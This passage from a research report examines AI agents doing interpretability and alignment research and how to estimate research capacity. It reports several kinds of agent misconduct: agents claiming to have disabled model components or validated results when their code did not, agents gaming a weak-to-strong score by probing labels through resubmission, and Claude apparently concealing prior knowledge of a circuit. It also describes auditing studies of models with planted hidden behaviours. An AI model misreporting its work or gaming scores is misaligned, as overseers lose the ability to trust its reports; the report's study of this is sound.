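Published explanations can be wrong or incomplete, so an agent graded on agreement with them can lose marks for an accurate answer. An earlier paper described one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

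The agent may also know the answer already. One of the six circuits was the well-known GPT-2 small circuit for choosing between two names, and Claude Opus 4.1 could list that circuit's attention heads and what each one does from memory. It didn't mention this while supposedly investigating the circuit, and it mostly avoided the original paper's terminology, so an evaluator could easily have missed that it knew the answer. An agent that reproduced the paper's explanation from memory would also reproduce its gaps, including the 63 missing parts that Zhang and colleagues later found. For circuits it didn't appear to know, Claude could sometimes guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

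Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its explanations of the two-name circuit got much worse once more than about 70% of the data was shuffled, so the agent was using the evidence. With less shuffled data, its accuracy hardly changed. It may have remembered the answer or found enough of the real pattern in the remaining data.

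Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need a published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, they separately swap the weights that decide where a head looks (KQ) and the weights that decide what it passes on (OV). They then measure how far each swap changes the probabilities of the next word. If $D_{KQ}$ and $D_{OV}$ are the two changes, the distance between the heads is

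$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{KQ} + D_{OV}\right)$$

A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance from the rest of its group and $b$ its average distance from the nearest other group. Its score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

which ranges from −1 to 1. The grouping's score is the average over all heads.

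For the two-name circuit in GPT-2 small, the experts' groups score 0.21, the agent's average 0.03 and random groups −0.28. The agent found some real structure, but less than the experts did. For the largest circuit, which has 64 heads in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the experts' groups score 0.17 and the agent's −0.13, not far above the −0.24 for random groups.

The measure could help researchers choose between several runs of an agent. They can't use it to check whether the agent's descriptions are true, because an agent can group the right attention heads together and still be wrong about what they do.

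### Auditing agents

Agents make it much easier to repeat a game like Anthropic's, in which four human teams looked for a model's hidden objective. In 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had auditing agents investigate the same model in place of the human teams, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* extends the idea to 56 models.

Sheshadri and colleagues made versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained in each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to stop the model from confessing, for a total of $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. It ended each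 investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. It made 16 attempts at every combination of model and set-up, or 11,648 investigations in total.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. With the best tool, it succeeded 58% of the time. That tool had another language model write a variety of unfinished texts and showed the auditor how the target model completed them. The three best tools all used only what the target model wrote, without looking inside it.

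Tools that read or changed the model's internals raised average success from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the more effective training against confession. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, made it admit to faults it didn't have, so the auditor followed false leads.

Sometimes a tool produced good evidence that the auditor failed to use. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that just reproduced the expected test results. An SAE revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model had a hidden bias against AI regulation. SAE features about AI regulation helped the auditor find the bias in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone, but the auditor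 succeeded in 15 of 16 with the text-completion tool.

A stronger auditor might make better use of the internal tools. The models may also have been easier to audit with methods that study behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar test on models with planted biases in clinical decisions. Agents that couldn't look inside a model did better the more often the model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. Internal tools would be most valuable for models that don't mention their faults.

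### Do internal tools help with natural behaviour?

Flaws that researchers plant may be unusually easy to find with tools that look inside a model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead tested such tools on odd behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained.

They first used an agent to find such behaviour and its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code containing the names "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts. The agent tested whether these names caused the error by changing them to "a" and "b", and the model then made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. A full investigation of this kind takes 5 to 15 experiments and costs about $1 to $2.

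The results of these experiments became the answer key for a prediction test. A second agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In some versions, it could also use one of three tools for examining the model's internals: SAEs, natural language autoencoders, or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activity.

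None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did the predicting, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings for each tool.

The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's output contained an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. In a game with a planted flaw, an agent can often look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the prompt. This doesn't work if the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, like the word "max".

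Karvonen and colleagues compared the tools only with reading the conversation. They didn't let the predicting agent run behavioural tests, since trying the edited prompt would have given it the answer. For the same reason, they didn't let it change the model's internal activity, so the study provides little evidence about the causal methods that circuit research relies on. AuditBench comes closer to comparing internal tools with behavioural testing, and behavioural testing did better in it.

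Internal tools might be better at finding possible causes than at judging them. But Karvonen and colleagues found that in all four published cases where natural language autoencoders had helped explain a behaviour, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are very few, and a cause is easier to guess once someone knows how to describe the behaviour clearly. Still, the result suggests that agents should try guessing from a description before they look inside a model.

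### Who checks the agents?

In a November 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan called the subject a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments run entirely on computers, tools are plentiful, and researchers can test causal claims by changing the model. General-purpose agents could already do such research when asked, so Tan thought the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing agents' work and deciding whether to trust it.

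Tan's group is building a second agent, MechEvalAgent, to do some of the reviewing. It takes a research agent's plan, code and findings, and makes three checks:

- **Coherence:** whether the code carries out the plan.
- **Reproducibility:** whether another agent can rerun or rewrite the code and get the same result.
- **Generalisability:** whether the finding holds in new situations and helps an agent predict what will happen there.

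The first check can catch some serious faults that someone reading only the written report could miss. In one case, a research agent claimed to have disabled parts of a model, but its code had not disabled them. In another, an agent said it had validated a circuit component, but it had only checked that the component was on the list the agent had been given.

Generalisability is harder to check because human reviewers disagree about what it requires. A result about GPT-2 might need to hold for other prompts, tasks or models. Tan also acknowledges that nobody knows how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself. If the research agent and the reviewing agent use similar models, they may make the same mistakes.

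Small errors also compound when one agent builds on another's work. Barez and colleagues list this among the main risks of automated interpretability, along with people's tendency to trust automated results too readily. Suppose an agent describes each feature correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. An explanation that relies on ten of these descriptions has a 35% chance of getting all ten right, and someone still has to find any that are wrong.

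### From single tasks to whole projects

In most of these tests, people had already done part of the project. Khan and colleagues, like Haklay and colleagues, gave their agents circuits that someone else had located. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to do nearly the whole project. A person supplies a topic, and separate agents then propose hypotheses, run experiments, check the results and decide what to revise, using a database of 13,000 studies and a library of 32 methods.

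In one project, Mechanist studied how models separate facts from other people's beliefs. If a prompt says that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, a model may wrongly give Los Angeles as the real location, or wrongly say that James thinks it is in New Jersey, where it was held. In Pythia-1B, Mechanist identified different attention heads for questions about facts and questions about beliefs. Disabling one head reduced accuracy about beliefs from 86% to 34%, but accuracy about facts only from 78% to 71%. Disabling random heads made little difference. Mechanist then traced how the two abilities developed during training, and used the heads to improve the model's answers.

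This is a complete piece of research with a sensible causal test, but Pythia-1B is a small model, and a few successful projects don't show how often the system succeeds. Wang and colleagues also asked Mechanist to test the main claims of 16 recent papers without giving it the papers. Human experts scored its work at 83% for experimental design, 87% for its use of data, 92% for carrying out the experiments and 86% for analysis. These scores were roughly 9 to 13 points higher than those of Claude Code, which used Claude Opus 4.8. Including some false claims would have made the test more informative, because all the claims came from published papers and an agent that tended to confirm whatever it was told would have had an advantage.

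Agents can therefore already do much of the middle of a project. They search for features, propose reasonable explanations, write code and run standard experiments, at least on open models. They are less reliable at designing tests that could disprove their explanations, and at revising those explanations when the results contradict them. A supervisor has to check a newcomer's work for the same problems. Wang and colleagues recommend that people continue to set the goals and the standards of evidence.

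We know least about whether agents can choose good questions. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate hypotheses from Mechanist and two other systems for novelty, impact and testability, and it rated Mechanist's highest. These ratings measure how promising an idea looks to another AI model. Testing research taste would require letting agents choose their own projects, carrying those projects out and finding out which were worth doing. The tests also used models much smaller than the largest private ones, for which explanations would matter most for safety and be hardest for outsiders to check.

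## How should research capacity be counted when agents run experiments?

Agents can do much of the middle of an interpretability project, so headcount alone now understates how much research a group can do. Counting every 40 agent-hours a week as another researcher would usually overstate it by a lot, because agents speed up some parts of a project and leave others almost unchanged.

### Speeding up part of a project

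Suppose a researcher spends seven weeks writing code, running experiments and collecting results, and three weeks choosing the question, interpreting the results and checking them. If agents do the first part ten times faster, it takes 0.7 weeks, and the whole project takes 3.7 weeks instead of ten, which is 2.7 times as fast. Even if agents did their part instantly, three weeks of human work would remain, so the project could run at most 3.3 times as fast.

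In general, if agents do a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster,

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

| Share of the project that agents do | Ten times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |

If agents already do 70% of a project ten times faster, giving them another 20% of it helps much more than making them ten times faster again. The researcher could also start a second project while agents work on the first. But each project would still take three weeks of the researcher's time, so the researcher could finish at most 3.3 times as many projects in a year as without agents.

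Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude began to write code faster than people could review it.

Using agents can also add to the human part of the work. If the researcher in the example needs an extra half-week to correct the agents and check their additional results, the speed-up falls from 2.7 to 2.4.

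Another method is to count how long the agents' work would have taken a person. This exaggerates the gain from low-priority jobs, many of which are worth doing only because agents can do them so easily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that greatly reduced one type of software error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The company is unlikely to have assigned someone to this for that long, so the fixes were probably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

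### What the AI companies report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation as of mid-August. Before June, the agents' total was below the human total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the 3.1 workdays to 24.8 hours of agent runtime for each eight-hour human day, including the runtime of agents that other agents started.

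Agent runtime measures how long agents run, regardless of what they accomplish. An agent that repeats a failed experiment all night adds as many hours as one that makes a discovery in the same time. Adding these hours to the headcount would count each researcher as 4.1 people and raise the 2025 count of interpretability researchers from 122 to 500.

OpenAI also reports that, on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the agents. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

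Anthropic instead estimates the share of its AI research and development that AI does. In August 2026, Claude "led" about 26% of this work, and Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that the company will publish such measures regularly. According to IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories, with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

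Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. By August, it was at least collaborating on over 90%, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

The 26% is hard to convert into a speedup. If people no longer spent any time on that part and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. But people still have to supervise the work Claude leads, which makes the gain smaller, and Claude also helps with most of the rest, which makes it larger. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also pointed out that the share of work AI does doesn't reflect how AI changes which work a company chooses to do.

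METR tried to measure AI's effect on progress itself. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, AI raised it by a factor of about 1.7.

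The estimate is fairly fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

None of these figures measures interpretability research alone. OpenAI's cover its whole research organisation, Anthropic's cover the development of its models, and METR's measure how good the resulting models are. Agents may have helped interpretability more than average because its experiments run entirely on computers, or less than average because its goals are often vague.

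Doubling the pace of progress could require researchers to get much more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that models improve through both training compute and better algorithms. If training compute kept growing at the same pace, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute grows as before, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

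The squaring comes from assuming equal weights. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a 2.5-fold improvement would need 3.7 times the labour, and with a weight of 0.3 it would need 21 times. Nobody knows the right weight for AI development in general, let alone for interpretability.

### Agents against people

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, compared agents with people on an open problem in AI safety. A weak model labels some training data, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from it. The aim is for the strong model to do as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The score is the share of the gap that a method closes:

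$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{strong model's result} - \text{weak model's result}}{\text{result with correct labels} - \text{weak model's result}}$$

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including training compute.

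The agents had some advantages over the two people. If the people worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people also tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones.

The agents' best method worked less well on some other problems. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), it scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still double the human result. When Wen and colleagues tried another top method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

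The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not foreseen. For example, an agent could work out a correct label by changing one answer in its predictions, resubmitting them and checking whether the score rose. On the maths problems, agents noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they could score well without solving the intended problem.

Anthropic's second comparison, in August, involved more people. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents try to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, out of small models. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the agents could see every earlier method's score. For the human side, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas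 covering seven of the behaviours.

The best agent method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, it did 20% better, according to Anthropic. The agents' methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between the researchers and the agents wasn't fair. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing its result, while the agents' top result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. With that many attempts, luck alone raises the top score. The costs are also hard to compare. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, but the $4 doesn't include the GPU.

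In a second, more informative part of the study, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. For problems like these, having an experienced researcher suggest where to start seems to add little.

A third study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), had much less favorable results. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to answer them. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

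The agents' papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, according to a summary by MINT Research. The agents misjudged what would be good enough to publish. They also had trouble abandoning failed approaches, drifted from their instructions, and responded unimaginatively when they found a flaw in their research design. One grader called their methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The main agent used Claude Opus 4.8, and a run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra failed in nearly all the same ways.

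Two papers and five runs are a very small sample. The graders had spent months on the same questions, which made them well qualified but may also have made them less open to a different approach. Some of the team had publicly doubted that AI would soon be able to improve itself without people. But they had recorded their predictions in advance, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which never happened. Newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 might also do better.

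### Goals with a score

The agents in both Anthropic studies were trying to raise a score. An agent with a score can try 150 ideas, keep the one that scores best, and lose only half an hour of training on each bad one. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves whether a result was interesting, whether it answered the question, and when to give up, all of which require research taste.

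Agents may be improving at such decisions. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, rated the suggestions from Anthropic's best model of November 2025 above the human's choice 51% of the time. For its best model of April 2026, the figure was 64%. The human had chosen badly in all these cases, so the result doesn't mean that Claude generally has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

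Interpretability includes tasks of both kinds, and many in between:

| Task | Can one score the result? |
|---|---|
| Make the training of an SAE run faster | Yes, by timing it and checking that the SAE is just as good |
| Find a flaw that someone planted in a model | Yes, because someone knows the answer |
| Find the feature that best matches a concept | Mostly, though different measures can favour different features |
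| Explain a circuit in an ordinary model | Partly, by testing predictions, but nobody has the full answer |
| Find out why a model attacked a computer system | Only once someone has proposed a cause to test |
| Choose which behaviours are worth explaining | No |

The agents that did well on interpretability benchmarks mostly worked on tasks near the top of this table, but the questions that matter most for safety tend to be nearer the bottom.

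Researchers can sometimes move a question up the table by designing a good test, as Google DeepMind's team tries to do with its proxy tasks. Agents make such tests more valuable, because a hundred agents can start raising the score the same day. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and trying ideas to designing the evaluations that agents work on.

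A bad test also wastes more work when agents run the experiments. If today's agents had worked on improving SAEs' reconstruction scores, the field could have produced hundreds of better-scoring designs in a few weeks without learning anything about whether they were useful. People would still have had to notice that this was the wrong score to improve.

### One supervisor, many agents

An experienced researcher who can properly supervise only a few newcomers can start any number of agents, but someone has to understand and check what the agents produce. If a supervisor has 20 hours a week for this and each result takes an hour, only 20 results a week get a proper check, whether the agents deliver 20 or 2,000.

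Good reporting can reduce the time a person spends checking an agent's work. Chen and colleagues had each agent write a short paper about its method before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A separate AI monitor checked that the code matched the paper. A person could then understand the method without rerunning it. Wen and colleagues spent far less time verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them, although they expect verification to get harder if agents learn to optimise only for the score. Explanations of natural behaviour in a model may already be harder to verify, since no score can confirm them.

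Agents can also take over some of the help that supervisors give researchers. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold regular sessions for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. In interpretability, if an agent finds the bug in a newcomer's probe, the mentor has more time to discuss whether the project makes sense.

### A hundred copies of the same researcher

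Agents based on the same model tend to have the same ideas. Wen and colleagues sorted every idea their agents proposed into eleven families and measured the variety with Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents working on family $i$. If nine agents each work on a different family, $H$ is about 3.2. If six work on one family and three on another, it is 0.9. Agents that chose their own directions quickly crowded into a few families. When the researchers gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to start from, the variety lasted longer, and the agents raised the score faster and further.

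In the August study, teams whose five agents each began with a different human idea did no better than the others, and the variety of ideas didn't predict a team's performance. The agents had read a survey of earlier methods and could see each other's results, which may have given them enough variety already. Agents can also avoid exact repetition more easily than people, because they can read everything their colleagues have tried, including the failures that people rarely publish.

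Copies can still share a mistake. Suppose $n$ agents each estimate how strongly an attention head affects a model's answer, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of $\rho$. Averaging their estimates is only as accurate as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.2, a hundred agents are worth about five independent researchers, and a million agents wouldn't be worth more. Using models from several companies might lower the correlation, but Kirgis and colleagues found nearly the same failures in models from two of them.

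### Who pays for the agents

Agents compete for compute with the experiments they run, and often with each other. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use was using over $600 worth of agents a day, at the prices outside customers pay. That is over $150,000 per researcher across 250 working days. A university group of four who worked the same way would spend over $600,000 a year on agents, in addition to the cost of running experiments on its own GPUs.

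Even OpenAI has less compute than it could use. In August, new security rules cut the GPU time spent on one kind of training experiment with its Astra models by 59% in a week. Similar experiments on other models expanded to use about 85% of the freed GPU time.

An interpretability agent that studies GPT-2 small needs little compute beyond what it takes to run the agent itself. But if 20 agents each need to train a cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2 2B, and each transcoder occupies all eight of a group's H100s for a day, the last run starts almost three weeks after the first. Adding agents to such a group would mostly lengthen the queue. Agents therefore add most to research capacity at the large companies, where compute is plentiful, and in projects that need very little compute.

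### Is a junior researcher worth more or less?

Agents are good at the tasks supervisors usually give newcomers, such as writing code for an experiment someone else has designed, and they are much cheaper. Employers who spoke to MATS therefore expected demand for junior staff to fall.

But an agent could also make a newcomer more useful. Someone with a good idea and little programming experience can now test it in an afternoon. Newcomers also get feedback sooner and more practice interpreting results. This could help them develop research taste faster, if they examine the results instead of just passing them on.

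The August study suggests that agents also reduce the value of some senior work, since experienced researchers' ideas gave the agents no advantage. When a problem has a good score, senior researchers' hunches and junior researchers' code may both be worth little. People who can design the score or work without one become more valuable, and they are mostly senior.

If employers use agents instead of hiring junior researchers, fewer people will get the years of practice they need to become mentors. Agents could then raise output for a few years while slowing the growth in the number of people able to judge it.

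### Estimating effective research capacity

Effective research capacity is the number of unaided full-time researchers who would produce the same output as a given mix of people, agents and compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that an uplift of four means a company would be equally happy with its AI systems or with staff who could do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI.

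Asking researchers how much AI increases their output doesn't work well. In March 2026, 130 research staff at Anthropic estimated, at the median, that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and Redwood Research's essay calls a real fourfold increase very unlikely. In a review of one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because it was small and partly because people answer such questions poorly.

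A better method would record the human hours that each stage of a project takes, with and without agents. Here is how that might look for a small interpretability project, with invented numbers:

| Stage | Hours without agents | Human hours with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 10 | 10 |
| Writing and debugging code | 40 | 6 |
| Running experiments | 20 | 3 |
| Interpreting and checking results | 20 | 26 |
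| Writing up | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

Suppose a researcher finishes twice as many projects with agents as without them. Other researchers later check the results, and 80% of the unaided projects hold up, compared with 60% of those that used agents. The researcher then produces $2 \times 0.6/0.8 = 1.5$ times as many sound results with agents.

If all 122 researchers in the 2025 count gained this much, they would do the work of 183 unaided people who never repeated each other's work. Real people do, so it would take more of them. If progress rises with the number of researchers to the power $\lambda$, the field's effective capacity is

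$$122 \times 1.5^{1/\lambda}$$

which is about 209 if $\lambda$ is 0.75 and 275 if it is 0.5. Cotra makes the same point about Anthropic. Researchers who work ten times as fast are worth more than a team ten times as large, because a large team has to coordinate. But the formula assumes that there is enough compute and that agents don't cause extra duplication. If everyone's agents suggest the same experiments, the capacity could be below 183.

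Nobody has published the data needed to count research capacity when agents run experiments. The most convincing data would come from an experiment that randomly assigned access to agents across projects, recorded the hours spent on each stage, and had experts grade the results without knowing which projects had access. Projects vary a lot in how long they take. If most take between about half and twice as long as the typical one, the experiment would need about 12 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in speed, and about 35 in each to detect a 1.5-fold increase.

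Fellowship programmes would be a good place to try this, because their projects start together and last about the same time. Several programmes would have to pool their interpretability fellows to get enough projects. Few fellows would agree to work without agents, but a programme could randomly give some an agent budget of $20 a day and others $200. This would measure the value of additional agents rather than the value of having any, which is what someone deciding how to spend the next $10,000 needs to know.

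Fellowship projects are short, so they would give little information about the most open-ended work. To study that work, interpretability researchers could share their unpublished questions with Kirgis and colleagues, who have invited volunteers for further rounds. AI companies could help by publishing separate results for interpretability from the measures they already use.

Any estimate would need to be updated often. The share of work at Anthropic led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, about as long as it takes to run a fellowship and grade the projects. Repeating a small set of standard projects every few months, with the agents researchers were using at the time, would show how fast the figure was changing.
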